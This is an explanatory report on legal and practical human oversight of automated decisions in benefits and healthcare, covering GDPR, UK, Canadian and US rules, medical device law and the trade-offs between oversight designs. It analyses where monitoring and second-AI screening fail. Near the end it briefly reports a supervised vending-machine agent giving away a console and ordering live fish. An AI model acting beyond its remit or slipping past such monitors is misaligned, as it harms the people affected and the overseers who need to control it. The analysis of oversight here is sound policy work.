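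Benefits agencies will usually rely on the exception for decisions authorised by law. Germany's social code, for instance, lets an authority issue a fully automated decision unless there is reason for an official to handle the case. The authority must also consider relevant facts from the claimant that the automated procedure would miss, such as Ruth's holiday pay. But Article 22 expressly guarantees a right to human intervention only under the contract and consent exceptions. Where a statute authorises the automation, the legislature chooses the safeguards, which need only be "suitable".

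The hardest question is how much a person must do before a decision stops being solely automated. Under guidelines that EU data protection authorities adopted in 2018, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied a similar test to Uber, which argued that its staff had reviewed the automated fraud findings behind some drivers' dismissals. The court found that Uber had not shown this review to be much more than symbolic.

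The Court of Justice closed a related gap in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave it a poor score for her. When she asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score, it explained its method only in general terms and treated the weights as a trade secret. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that the bank made the decision. If that were right, she could not have required anyone to explain the score, because the bank was unable to and SCHUFA had not made a decision.

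The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to refusal almost every time.

Ruth's agency could be in the same position if it buys fraud scores from an outside company and its officers nearly always follow them. If the agency runs the software itself, no second organisation is involved, and a court can directly consider whether the officers' involvement was real. In either case, an agency whose officers overturn one score in 500 will find it hard to argue that they are making the decisions, unless the scores really are that accurate.

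Article 22 gives little detail on what good oversight involves, and has no equivalent of the stop button, the trained overseer or the logs. Where it gives people a right to human intervention, they usually have to ask for it. The low appeal rate for nursing care denials in the United States suggests that many people don't.

### The United Kingdom

Article 22 of the EU's GDPR forbids organisations from making significant decisions about people by software alone unless an exception applies. The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, then rewrote Article 22 in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Under the new rules, in force since February 2026, an organisation may make most such decisions by software alone, provided it tells people about the decisions and lets them make their case, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome.

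A decision is solely automated under the Act if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The Act does not define "meaningful", but it requires organisations to consider, among other things, how far they relied on profiling to reach the decision. This suggests that an officer who confirms a fraud score has to do more to count as meaningfully involved than one who checks a date of birth. Ministers can specify by regulation what does or does not count as meaningful involvement. The Act sets no minimum time for a review and no rate at which reviewers must disagree with the system.

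The old restriction still applies to especially sensitive data, such as health data. A decision that relies on such data can be fully automated only if the person explicitly consents, or if the decision serves a substantial public interest and is either necessary for a contract or has a basis in law. So a British benefits agency could automate Ruth's refusal and offer her a human review afterwards, while a clinic that automated Daniel's renewal would probably need his explicit consent first. The restriction is sensible for Daniel, but it doesn't protect Ruth, who could lose her flat over a decision that uses data no more sensitive than payroll dates.

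### Canada

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making is the only one of these general rules that ties the human role to a score. It covers federal departments and has applied to systems developed or bought since April 2020. Before a department uses a system, it completes a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which places the system at one of four levels:

| Level | Share of maximum risk score | Typical effect on people | Who makes the final decision |
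|---|---|---|---|
| I | Up to 25% | Little or none, brief and reversible | The system may |
| II | 26–50% | Moderate, short-term and probably reversible | The system may |
| III | 51–75% | High, lasting and hard to reverse | A person must |
| IV | 76–100% | Very high, irreversible | A person must |

Other duties, such as expert review, increase with the level. Departments must publish the assessment, give notice that a decision will involve automation, explain decisions afterwards and tell people how to challenge them.

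Safeguards can lower a system's level. If a department scores at least 80 percent on the questions about how it will reduce risk, the tool takes 15 percent off the risk score. A system that scores 58 percent of the maximum starts at Level III, where a person must make the final decision. The deduction lowers its score to about 49 percent, which puts it at Level II, where the system can decide alone. The department fills in the questionnaire about its own system, and a few answers can determine whether a person reads the file, though there is a reasonable case for rewarding good safeguards.

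Employment insurance is a federal programme in Canada, so the directive would cover a claim like Ruth's. The provinces run most healthcare, so the directive would not usually cover Daniel's prescription.

### United States federal agencies

In the United States, the general rules come from OMB's April 2025 memorandum, M-25-21. It applies to federal agencies that use high-impact AI. The list of uses that it presumes to be high-impact includes eligibility for federal benefits, detection of benefit fraud, penalties in benefit cases, patient diagnosis and treatment, and the allocation of care under public insurance. For each high-impact use, the agency must:

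1. test the system before deployment, if necessary by sending it queries when the vendor will not share the code or data
2. complete an impact assessment, with comments from someone in the agency who did not help develop the system and the signature of the official who accepts the risk
3. monitor it for poor performance and harm, with periodic human review where feasible
4. train its operators to interpret the output and act on it
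5. ensure suitable human oversight, intervention and accountability, with a fail-safe where practicable
6. give people timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate
7. let users and the public submit feedback, where appropriate

The fifth practice is far less specific than Article 14 of the EU AI Act. The memorandum doesn't list what an overseer must be able to do, and each agency decides what is "suitable". It does require more paperwork than Article 14, since a named person has to sign to accept the risk.

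A use can be high-impact whether or not a person oversees it. But the label applies only if the AI's output is a principal basis for the decision, so agencies can argue that their officials rely mainly on other evidence. If an official decides that a use on the list of those presumed to be high-impact is not, the official must put the reasons in writing and the agency must publish a summary.

Agencies had 365 days to document these practices, and must safely stop any high-impact use that does not comply. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice for a specific system if following it would increase risk overall or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days, recertify it every year and publish a summary of the reasons. Pilots are exempt if they are small and short, the chief AI officer has certified them,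 people can opt in or out where possible, and the agency follows the practices where practicable.

The memorandum creates no rights for the public, so nobody can sue an agency simply for breaking it. It also does not cover the states, which run unemployment insurance, so Michigan could install another system like MiDAS without breaching it.

### What agencies had done by the deadline

The deadline was 3 April 2026. For its article *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, FedScoop contacted 28 agencies and read their inventories of AI uses.

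The Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs a large hospital system, had the most to do and seems to have done much of it. It filled in every compliance field for 90 deployed high-impact uses, including tools that help review colonoscopies and breast exams. It retired four others or moved them back to pre-deployment. The Department of Labor said it had met every requirement, but it listed only one high-impact use, a tool that removes personal information from records.

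Other agencies' assurances did not always match their inventories. A NASA spokesperson said its one high-impact system had the proper guardrails, but the inventory showed the agency was still developing monitoring protocols and had not completed the independent review. The State Department gave no information about appeals for its two remaining high-impact uses. The Environmental Protection Agency had not met all the requirements for the one high-impact use it had deployed.

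The Environmental Protection Agency relabelled a records management system as not high-impact, and the Department of Energy did the same with two versions of Microsoft's Copilot assistant. These decisions may well have been right, since an office assistant is rarely a principal basis for a decision about anyone's rights, but relabelling is also the easiest way to comply. FedScoop found that waivers were rare. One of the few in use covered a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory that the Department of Energy did not class as high-impact.

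The departments of Transportation, Commerce, Justice, Homeland Security, and Health and Human Services neither replied nor published an updated inventory. Health and Human Services runs Medicare, including the current test of AI in prior authorization. Homeland Security had been under a partial government shutdown for more than 50 days. But an analyst at the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, told FedScoop that agencies had been working on similar practices since March 2024, when the Biden administration issued the earlier version of the policy.

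No government-wide audit appears to have followed. FedScoop's survey is useful, but it relies on agencies' own reports. A completed human oversight field describes an arrangement but doesn't show whether an overseer ever caught an error.

### The rules side by side

| Rule | Who must act | Does human sign-off remove the duty? | What people must be able to do | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
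| EU AI Act, Articles 14, 26 and 27 | Provider and deployer | No | Trained staff can override and stop the system | 2 December 2027 (Annex III) or 2 August 2028 (Annex I); 2 August 2030 for existing public systems |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Organisation responsible for the decision | Yes, if the involvement is real | Affected people can obtain human intervention under some exceptions | May 2018 |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act | Organisation responsible for the decision | Yes, if it is meaningful | Affected people can obtain human intervention and contest the outcome | February 2026 |
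| Canada's directive | Federal departments | No | Staff make the final decision at Levels III and IV | April 2020 |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | Federal agencies | Only if the AI is no longer a principal basis | Staff provide "suitable" oversight; affected people can appeal when appropriate | April 2026 |

### Was the EU delay needed?

EU lawmakers said they postponed the rules because technical standards and the national enforcement authorities were late, which made compliance more expensive than expected.

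Evidence supports the claim that the system was not ready. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), in its October 2026 update, reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard, on quality management, and were still developing the rest. The Future of Privacy Forum found that only a handful of countries had notified the Commission of a single point of contact for the Act. If the duties had begun in August 2026, providers in many countries would have had no agreed way to show compliance and no settled regulator to report to.

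However, companies had known the original date since 2024, and public bodies were responsible for much of the delay. The Commission's guidelines on classification were due in February 2026 but came out in draft in May. The people these systems assess had no part in this but bear the consequences. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported in late November that civil society groups were urging EU leaders to back full enforcement.

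In the meantime, Article 22 of the GDPR still gives people some protection, and the SCHUFA judgment has widened its reach. National courts can also still strike down an unlawful refusal. But these protections mostly work one case at a time and after the harm, which is how Robodebt continued despite so many defeats in the tribunals. The postponed duties are meant to apply across all cases, before harm occurs.

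The argument from missing standards is strongest for Article 14, because a provider that has to redesign its software reasonably wants to know what regulators will accept. It is much weaker for Articles 26 and 27, because an agency doesn't need a technical standard to give its reviewers the authority to disagree or to write down whom its software might harm. Deployers do depend on providers' instructions for some details, and providers have no duty to write those instructions until Article 14 and the articles around it apply. But the agency itself controls its reviewers' authority and workload.

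The grace period is harder to defend. Retrofitting old software is expensive and replacing a benefits system takes time, but the grace period also covers new software. A system that an agency first installs in November 2027, a month before the new rules apply, has until August 2030 to meet them, and missing standards do not explain that delay. An agency that buys a system before the rules apply can still write the requirements of Article 14 into the contract, which will probably be cheaper than adding them later.

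## What do health regulators require of AI that acts without a clinician?

A company that wants its clinical AI to work without a clinician checking each result usually needs permission from a medical device regulator. Regulators in the United States and Europe have permitted a few products with narrow tasks, such as screening photographs of the eye for damage from diabetes. Device rules already apply, unlike the EU AI Act's main duties for high-risk systems, but they cover only the product's safety. Other laws determine who may prescribe a drug or refuse to pay for treatment. Daniel's chatbot raises both issues, because it judges whether his tablets are still suitable and then issues the prescription.

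### When software counts as a medical device

Software is generally a medical device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing or treating a disease. The Medical Devices Regulations 2002 set this test in Great Britain, while Northern Ireland follows EU rules, as the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare explains in its research report. The UK's device regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), set up the Commission as an advisory body in September 2025. Some products that only transcribe a consultation, summarise it or draft a letter for a clinician to review are not devices, according to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*.

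Because the test depends on purpose, Utah's dispute over whether a renewal is administrative or clinical would matter in Britain too. A company might call Daniel's chatbot an administrative tool to try to avoid device law. That argument seems weak, because the chatbot asks about his medical history and decides whether he can go another 90 days without seeing a doctor.

In the United States, the presence of a clinician is part of the legal test. Since 2016, federal law has excluded decision support software from the definition of a device if it meets four conditions:

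- it does not analyse medical images or signals
- it works with medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines
- it gives its recommendations to a health professional
- the professional can independently review the basis for each recommendation, and so does not have to rely mainly on the software

Software that acts without a clinician cannot meet the last two conditions for the exemption. A program that drafts Daniel's prescription renewal for a doctor and shows its reasons might need no authorisation, but it would lose the exemption if it sent the renewal to the pharmacy without the doctor's review.

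The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates devices in the United States, relaxed its reading of these conditions in guidance it revised in January 2026. The FDA had previously expected exempt software to offer a clinician a list of options. It now says it does not intend to enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The change does not help companies whose products replace clinicians rather than advise them.

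### How acting alone affects the risk class

A device's class determines how much scrutiny it gets before sale. Under Rule 11 of the EU's Medical Device Regulation, software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is Class IIa by default. It is Class IIb if those decisions could seriously worsen someone's health or lead to surgery, and Class III, the highest class, if they could cause death or irreversible harm.

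Rule 11 does not mention whether a clinician makes the decision, but the EU's guidance on it puts software that itself diagnoses or treats serious conditions in a higher class than software that informs a clinician. A separate rule puts closed-loop systems, which measure a patient and adjust treatment, in Class III. One of its examples is the automated defibrillator, which reads a heart rhythm and determines whether a shock is needed. So device law has long accepted machines that act without a clinician, at least where waiting for a doctor would be worse.

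In the EU, an independent body must assess medical software above Class I. Needing that assessment would also make Daniel's chatbot subject to the AI Act's high-risk duties.

Great Britain still uses an older set of classes. Many makers of AI software place their own products in Class I and declare that they comply. HTN reports that the Commission blamed this practice for a limited understanding of the risks to patients. The Commission thinks some of these products need more than self-registration before use.

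None of the three systems has a class for autonomy as such. Liu and Liu (2026), in *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*, propose a scale that would fill this gap:

| Level | What the software does |
|---|---|
| A0 | Provides information |
| A1 | Gives advice |
| A2 | Prepares an action, which a person must authorise for that patient |
| A3 | Acts within set limits, without authorisation for each patient |
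| A4 | Manages care over time and adapts as it goes |

The level applies to a specific task and action within a workflow, so one product can have several levels. Daniel's chatbot would be at A3 when it renews his tablets and at A0 when it tells him what they are for. For each use, Liu and Liu want a safety case and a record of what the software may do and under what conditions. They would withdraw permission when those conditions fail. They say A1 or A2 may remain the right level for some tasks. Nobody has yet shown that different people would assign the same level to the same product, and Liu and Liu call for independent tests of this.

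The scale separates the severity of a possible error from the chance that a person will catch it. Regulators need to know both, but Rule 11 mostly combines them.

### Devices that already reach a result alone

| Product | Result it can reach alone | What it passes to a person | Authorisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LumineticsCore (formerly IDx-DR) | No more than mild diabetic eye disease; screen again in 12 months | Positive results | FDA, 2018, Class II |
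| ChestLink | The chest X-ray is normal | Any X-ray it is not confident is normal | EU, 2022, Class IIb |
| DERM | The skin lesion is benign | Lesions that might be cancer | EU, 2025, Class III |

The FDA authorised IDx-DR in April 2018 for use in places such as primary care clinics, where no eye specialist is present. A staff member photographs both eyes with a specified camera, and the software either refers the patient to a specialist or advises another screening in a year. The software is for people aged 22 or over with diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of diabetic eye disease. The FDA told clinics not to use it on patients with symptoms such as persistent vision loss or floaters, or on pregnant patients, whose eye disease can worsen too quickly for a yearly check.

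The company tested the software on 900 patients at 10 primary care sites. It correctly identified 87.4 percent of those with more than mild disease and 89.5 percent of those without it. At those rates, if a clinic screened 1,000 patients and 100 had the disease, the software would miss about 13 of them and send around 95 people without it to a specialist. Missing 13 is bad, but many people with diabetes skip their yearly eye examination, and screening them during an ordinary visit may find disease that nobody would otherwise have looked for.

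ChestLink, made by the Lithuanian company Oxipit, issues a final report on an X-ray only when it is highly confident that the image shows nothing abnormal, and a radiologist reads the rest. DERM, made by the British company Skin Analytics, assesses magnified photographs of skin lesions from patients whom a doctor has referred for possible skin cancer. In 2025, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which advises the NHS on treatments and technology, recommended DERM for use while hospitals collect more evidence, including on how well it works for people with black or brown skin.

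A product that rules out skin cancer is in Class III, while one that clears chest X-rays, which can show lung cancer, is in Class IIb. The reason for the difference isn't obvious. The two makers defined their products' purposes differently, and the assessment bodies may have read Rule 11 differently.

All three products answer a narrow question from a standard image, and none of them starts a treatment. Their makers could compare each answer with a specialist's. Daniel's chatbot is harder to test because the right answer depends on facts it has to ask for, and a patient may not mention the ibuprofen.

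### When the software changes

A manufacturer normally needs a new authorisation for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. This requirement suits a hip implant better than software that its maker may want to improve every few weeks.

The FDA allows manufacturers to plan updates to AI devices through a predetermined change control plan, and it finalised guidance on these plans in December 2024. The manufacturer lists the changes it expects to make, explains how it will test each one and what result would count as a pass, and assesses the risks. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without seeking authorisation again. For example, the maker of an eye screening tool might use a plan to add a second camera model after showing that accuracy on the new images stays above a set level.

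A plan cannot take a device outside its intended use, so a company that sold the chatbot as an assistant to doctors would probably need a new authorisation to let it act without them. The EU AI Act also lets a provider plan changes in advance so that they do not trigger a new assessment under that Act.

### The FDA's position on Utah

The FDA does not appear to have applied these rules to prescription renewals in Utah. According to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), state and federal laws do not technically allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but Utah officials waived the requirements and the FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene.

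A state can waive only its own laws, but federal law leaves the licensing of prescribers to the states, so Utah can argue that it has the power to decide who or what may prescribe. A bill introduced in Congress in January 2025 would settle the question by letting AI count as a prescriber if a state permits it and the FDA has authorised the product. As the Associated Press describes it, the Utah pilot has the state's permission but not the FDA's authorisation, and the agency has refrained from intervening.

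This difference matters for Daniel. When the FDA authorised IDx-DR, it reviewed a trial and published the conditions of use. A decision not to intervene involves no comparable review, and the agency could reverse it after a single bad incident. Until then, the only regulators checking whether the chatbot asks about painkillers are Utah's, who agreed its terms with the company. (A later section covers those terms.)

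### State laws on insurance denials

Some US states also reserve certain insurance decisions for clinicians. California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, allows only a physician or another competent, licensed health professional to deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. An insurer can still use AI in its reviews, but the tool must consider the patient's own medical history and cannot rely solely on data about groups. This requirement addresses the complaint about nH Predict, which based its projections on "similar patients".

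Since September 2025, Texas has barred companies that review care for insurers from using an automated system to make all or part of a decision to deny care. An Arizona law that took effect in July 2026 aims to prevent rubber-stamping. It requires a medical director to review each denial individually and use independent medical judgment. The director may not rely solely on a recommendation from any other source.

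These laws let insurers automate approvals, which is sensible because a fast approval rarely harms a patient. But an insurer can formally comply by having a doctor sign off without a real review. UnitedHealth already says that its medical directors make the decisions. Arizona's requirement of independent judgment gives regulators stronger grounds to act, though proving a violation would probably take data on how long each review lasted and how often the doctor disagreed.

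The state laws would not have helped Gene Lokken's family either, because federal law overrides most state regulation of Medicare Advantage plans. The federal rules for those plans also require a physician or another suitable professional to review a denial based on medical necessity.

### The UK's National Commission

The UK government has gone further than the others in planning new rules for clinical AI. The MHRA asked the National Commission to advise on them, and the Commission gathered evidence from more than 12,000 people, according to the press release *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026).

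MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare Call for Evidence* (2026) drew 761 responses from the public call, which ran between December 2025 and February 2026. Of those who answered, 73 percent disagreed that the current framework is sufficient to ensure safety and performance standards, but groups differed on whether it was too loose or too restrictive. Among patients and members of the public, 77 percent found it too loose or somewhat loose, while 65 percent of industry respondents found it too restrictive or somewhat restrictive. Health professionals leaned towards "loose" (52 percent to 37) and healthcare providers towards "restrictive" (48 percent to 38).

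The respondents chose to take part, so the percentages do not represent the country. The disagreement between groups is probably more informative than the overall result, which depends on how many from each group replied.

Respondents agreed more about autonomy. The MHRA reports a strong consensus that AI should support professionals and not be fully responsible for clinical decisions, and patients expected a human clinician to check decisions that involve AI. The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare also held smaller workshops, where people with learning disabilities set what it called "red lines" around high-stakes decisions and unpaid carers wanted a way to stop a system that was causing harm. A product that tells patients their lesion is benign without a dermatologist's review goes beyond what many of these people said they would accept.

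The Commission published 44 recommendations on 10 September 2026. They include:

- staged authorisation for new models
- monitoring in real use for as long as a device is in service
- a way for manufacturers to get planned changes authorised in advance
- a new classification system that deals with the weaknesses of self-declared Class I
- fines for manufacturers that break the rules
- a public, searchable source of safety information on each AI device

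On 6 October the government accepted all 44 recommendations. MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations* (2026) records the acceptance and sets out delivery priorities and initial next steps. Acceptance does not itself change the Medical Devices Regulations, so a British company that could declare its software Class I in September can still do so until new rules take effect.

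### Who is responsible when no clinician takes part?

The Commission's "shared-responsibility model" gives separate duties to manufacturers, healthcare providers, professionals and regulators. When a manufacturer sells a product to a hospital, their contract should state which risk controls each will maintain. HTN reports that the Commission wanted this to stop frontline staff being "left carrying the full weight" of responsibility after launch.

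A clinician can be blamed for an error that someone else was better placed to prevent. A doctor who has to sign 300 AI-written renewals in an afternoon is in this position. The Commission warned of doctors becoming a "liability sink", a phrase welcomed by Medical Protection, an organisation that defends doctors against claims, in Healthcare Management's *'L-plate' style staged authorisations recommended for AI healthcare*. The October 2026 review *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* says that a nominal human in the loop is not sufficient oversight.

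A contract for Daniel's renewal could require the company to make sure the chatbot asks about painkillers and to tell the clinic whenever the company changes the questions. The clinic would keep enough doctors available to take the patients the chatbot transfers, and would check a sample of renewals. Each doctor would be responsible for the patients who reached them. If the chatbot renewed Daniel's tablets without asking about ibuprofen, no clinician would have made a decision, so the company and the clinic would be responsible.

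The Commission's evidence barely covers this situation. Its call for evidence offered two scenarios to consider, both involving a professional. In one, the professional wrongly overrides a correct AI, and in the other, the professional follows an incorrect one. Even with a professional involved, respondents disagreed about whether the professional, the provider or the manufacturer should be liable. Three quarters of patients and members of the public called existing liability law unfit for AI, while 62 percent of industry respondents thought it worked in most cases but left some gaps.

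A contract between a hospital and a manufacturer can settle which of them pays, but Daniel is not a party to it, and a small clinic may have to accept whatever terms a large supplier offers. Medical Protection was disappointed that the Commission made no specific recommendations on updating product liability law, which determines when an injured person can claim against a manufacturer. The Commission did ask the health department to bring organisations together so that patients can get redress for substandard care. On the day the Commission published its report, NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the NHS in England, published guidance on how its schemes apply when NHS organisations use AI.

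*Beyond the algorithm* (Agyei, 2026) uses the term "accountability vacuum" for cases where the law exists but nobody has clearly taken on the work of validating, monitoring or correcting a system. One of its examples is an eye screening tool developed by Google and used in Thailand. Google researchers reported in 2020 that the tool had rejected about a fifth of the photographs nurses took in its first six months, often because of poor lighting in the clinics. Its designers had intended it to err on the side of caution, but some patients whose photographs were rejected had to travel to a specialist elsewhere, and whoever had tested the algorithm was not responsible for fixing the lighting.

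### What happens after launch

The shared-responsibility model relies on hospitals to monitor the software once it is running, but there is little evidence that they do. *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments. Nearly all involved doctors in development and testing, but none reported a formal mechanism for clinicians to oversee the system afterwards.

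Yesil, a doctor who writes about health AI, cites an unnamed review of 12 studies, none of which described continuing oversight, and concludes that oversight "vanishes" once software goes live. The finding, as Yesil describes it, supports a weaker claim, because 12 studies are few and a hospital could monitor its software without its researchers mentioning it in a paper about accuracy. Still, if continuing oversight were routine, at least one of the studies would probably have described it.

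Other reviews also find little information about software in use. *Performance of predictive AI-based clinical decision support systems across clinical domains*, published in March 2026, covers 50 studies. About three quarters of them tested the software only on old patient records. Four reported how often clinicians overrode the software's alerts, with rates from 12 to 38 percent.

Those override rates matter for anyone who wants to remove the clinician. They are not error rates, because clinicians can be wrong to override. Suppose clinicians reject 20 percent of a system's alerts and half of those rejections are correct. Clinicians are then preventing a wrong action on 10 percent of alerts, and an autonomous version that acted on every alert would take those actions. A hospital can estimate that percentage only if it records overrides and later checks whether they were correct.

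Software can also perform much worse in a new hospital than its maker reported. Hundreds of American hospitals were already using the Epic Sepsis Model, another of Agyei's examples, when Wong and colleagues published an independent test of it in 2021. At the University of Michigan's hospital, the model raised alerts on 18 percent of all patients but missed two thirds of the patients who developed sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Doctors there could still notice sepsis without the model.

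For this reason, *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a review of earlier reviews, advises buyers not to take market authorisation as sufficient evidence that a product is safe and fair in their own setting. It also finds that researchers have done much more to argue for monitoring than to work out how to do it. For example, they have not established which measurements should trigger action, or how to check accuracy when the outcome takes months to appear, such as a stroke that Daniel might have a year after the renewal.

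### Is device law too slow, or entry too easy?

The case for faster rules starts from the fact that device law was written for products unlike software. Lawrence Tallon, the MHRA's chief executive, told a parliamentary inquiry in June that his agency's rules assume a long development time, as with medicines, while AI develops much faster. The Commission thinks it will become impractical to identify and check every change to adaptive software before sale. It adds that AI models need regular updates to stay safe, and that the current framework does not make this easy.

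Delays in approving fixes can harm patients. Suppose the company behind Daniel's chatbot learns that it often fails to ask about painkillers. If a regulator took six months to approve a corrected version, each patient on a 90-day prescription could get two more renewals from the faulty one. The regulator could allow urgent safety fixes sooner, and the clinic could switch the chatbot off in the meantime. But switching it off would leave patients who use it because they cannot get an appointment unable to renew their prescriptions.

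The opposing argument is that AI devices already reach the market easily, and that making entry easier would leave patients to discover the faults. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched for evidence on every AI device that the FDA had cleared by December 2025. Only 34 of the 1,357, or 2.5 percent, were linked to a registered trial that followed patients forward in time. Three had been studied for outcomes that matter directly to patients, such as death or hospital readmission. Lunde partly blames the FDA's practice of clearing devices because they resemble earlier ones.

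These figures do not show that the other devices are unsafe. Many do modest jobs, such as measuring an organ on a scan, and a trial that counted deaths would be a poor way to test them. A radiologist also reviews most of their results. Software that acts alone lacks that review, so evidence that is tolerable for an assistive device may be far too weak for an autonomous one.

Both sides accept the need for monitoring after launch. In the MHRA's call for evidence, between 61 and 68 percent of every group, including industry, found the current monitoring arrangements insufficient. The Commission proposes that products enter earlier and regulators watch them more closely, which is reasonable if regulators do watch them. On present evidence, hospitals mostly lack the means to monitor AI. Jennifer Dixon, who runs the Health Foundation, the Commission's research partner, said "the real test" would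 be whether the NHS has the capacity, skills and systems to do so at the scale needed.

If the MHRA opens the faster route before hospitals build their monitoring, patients will carry the risk until that monitoring is in place. The MHRA could avoid this by making monitoring a condition of entry, so that a clinic could not switch on a chatbot like Daniel's until it had named the person who checks the renewals and given that person the hours to do it. The Health Research Authority's *Government response to AI in healthcare recommendations published* (2026) reports that the next phase of the AI Airlock, the MHRA's test programme, will concentrate on surveillance after launch, which is one step in this direction.

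## Where should a person stand in the process, and when should a case be handed over?

A clinic that names someone to check its chatbot's renewals still has to decide when that person sees them, and how many. Suppose a national benefits agency handles 8,000 cases a day and a careful review takes six minutes. Reviewing every case would take 800 hours, or 100 officers working eight hours without a break. An agency with five officers could require a signature on every case, but they would have only 18 seconds for each. The agency has to choose which cases people see and how to keep the others safe.

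### Six oversight designs

These designs fail in different ways, so an agency will usually want more than one.

| Design | What the overseer sees | Time to respond | What the overseer can stop | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior approval of every action | Each proposed action, with the file | As long as the queue allows | Any action, before it takes effect | High volume turns approval into a click |
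| Approval of listed actions only | Proposed actions on the list | The same, but for fewer cases | Listed actions | A harmful action is not on the list |
| Live monitoring | Totals and alerts | Seconds or minutes | Whatever the system has not yet done | Errors are too quiet or too fast |
| Retrospective review | Finished cases, often a sample | Days or weeks | Repeats of the same error | Nobody can undo the harm |
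| Limits on access | A list of permissions, before launch | Weeks | Whole categories of action | Permitted actions cause the harm |
| Screening by a second AI | Cases that the second AI flags | Depends on the number of flags | Flagged cases, if the system holds them | Both systems make the same mistake |

Prior approval of every action gives an officer the best chance to help Ruth. The officer sees the proposed refusal next to the payroll record and can phone her employer before anything happens. But as volume grows, the time for each case shrinks, and a signature looks the same whether or not anyone read the file. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, suggests tracking how often overseers override the system and how quickly they respond. Few overrides or very fast responses may mean that people have stopped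 checking. They may also mean that the system is right and the cases are easy, so the agency has to look at some of the approved cases again to find out. (The next section covers how well overseers catch errors.)

An agency can instead require approval only for listed actions. IMDA recommends approval for high-stakes actions, irreversible actions and unusual behaviour, plus anything else the user chooses. One of its case studies is CodeBuddy, an AI agent that writes software for engineers at the Chinese company Tencent. CodeBuddy can read files without approval. It needs approval for each session in which it edits them, but an engineer can approve some commands permanently. If a permitted command later appears in a suspicious form, CodeBuddy requires approval again.

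The weak point is the list. Ruth's agency would surely put refusals and debt cases on it. The agency might leave out a change to the recorded end date of her job, which looks like data entry but could decide her claim a week later.

Live monitoring gives an official very little time to react. At 8,000 cases in an eight-hour day, the software finishes about 17 a minute. If a fault takes ten minutes to set off an alert and the official takes five to respond, the software will have processed about 250 cases by then. Live monitoring is also poor at catching a fault that was there at launch, like the misreading of Ruth's holiday pay, because the refusal rate never jumps. Zhu and Cai warn against treating a takeover button as proof of effective control.

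Retrospective reviewers can spend longer on each case and see what happened afterwards, including the claimant's reply, but they can only protect people whose cases come later. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, argue that retrospective supervision becomes ineffective for managing the risks of autonomous AI. They are writing about how regulators supervise firms, but an agency that reviews its own software has the same problem if the harm is complete before anyone looks. Delaying the effect of a decision can help. If the software refuses Ruth's claim on Monday but holds the letter and keeps her payments going until Thursday, a reviewer who spots the mistake on Wednesday can correct it before it costs her anything.

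Limits on access work even when nobody is watching. Before launch, someone decides which records the system can read, which it can change and how fast it can act, and the surrounding software enforces those decisions. For higher-risk actions, IMDA prefers such limits to written instructions. An agent that has no tool for stopping a housing supplement can't stop one, whatever it infers from the payroll data. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (Foster, 2026) explains that such limits are more dependable because engineers can verify a small, separate program that blocks forbidden actions, while checking every plan an agent might produce may be impossible.

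Such limits would not catch a case like Daniel's. The pharmacy connection could reject any drug off the approved list, or any dose that differs from his last one, but it would still accept his renewal because every part of the order is permitted.

A second AI can read every case and pass the suspicious ones to a person. Suppose 2 percent of the agency's 8,000 decisions are wrong. If the screening system flags 80 percent of those 160 errors and 4 percent of the correct decisions, officers receive about 440 cases, including 128 errors. A random sample of the same size would contain about nine errors. But the other 32 errors take effect without human review, and they are unlikely to be a random subset of the 160. For example, if both systems learned from the same old claims, both may treat holiday pay as a sign of undeclared work.

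The later version of Anthropic's vending machine agent also had a second AI agent supervising it as "CEO". Gardhouse and colleagues recount that, at the Wall Street Journal, the system still gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish.

### How reversibility, severity and volume decide the choice

If an agency can cheaply undo an action, a person can check it afterwards. If it can't, a person or a fixed limit has to come first. Severity determines how much of a reviewer's time a case deserves, and volume determines whether the agency has that time. A single case can call for several designs, as with an agent that handles Ruth's claim from start to finish:

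| Action | Can the agency undo it? | Harm from a mistake | Suitable control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read her payroll records | Nothing to undo | Loss of privacy | Read-only access, with logs |
| Email her employer | No | The employer suspects her of fraud | Standard wording that an officer has approved |
| Pay the claim | Mostly | An overpayment | Automatic, with later checks on a sample |
| Refuse the claim | The money, but not an eviction | She loses her flat | Prior approval |
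| Recover the advance | Yes, slowly | Debt and distress | Prior approval |

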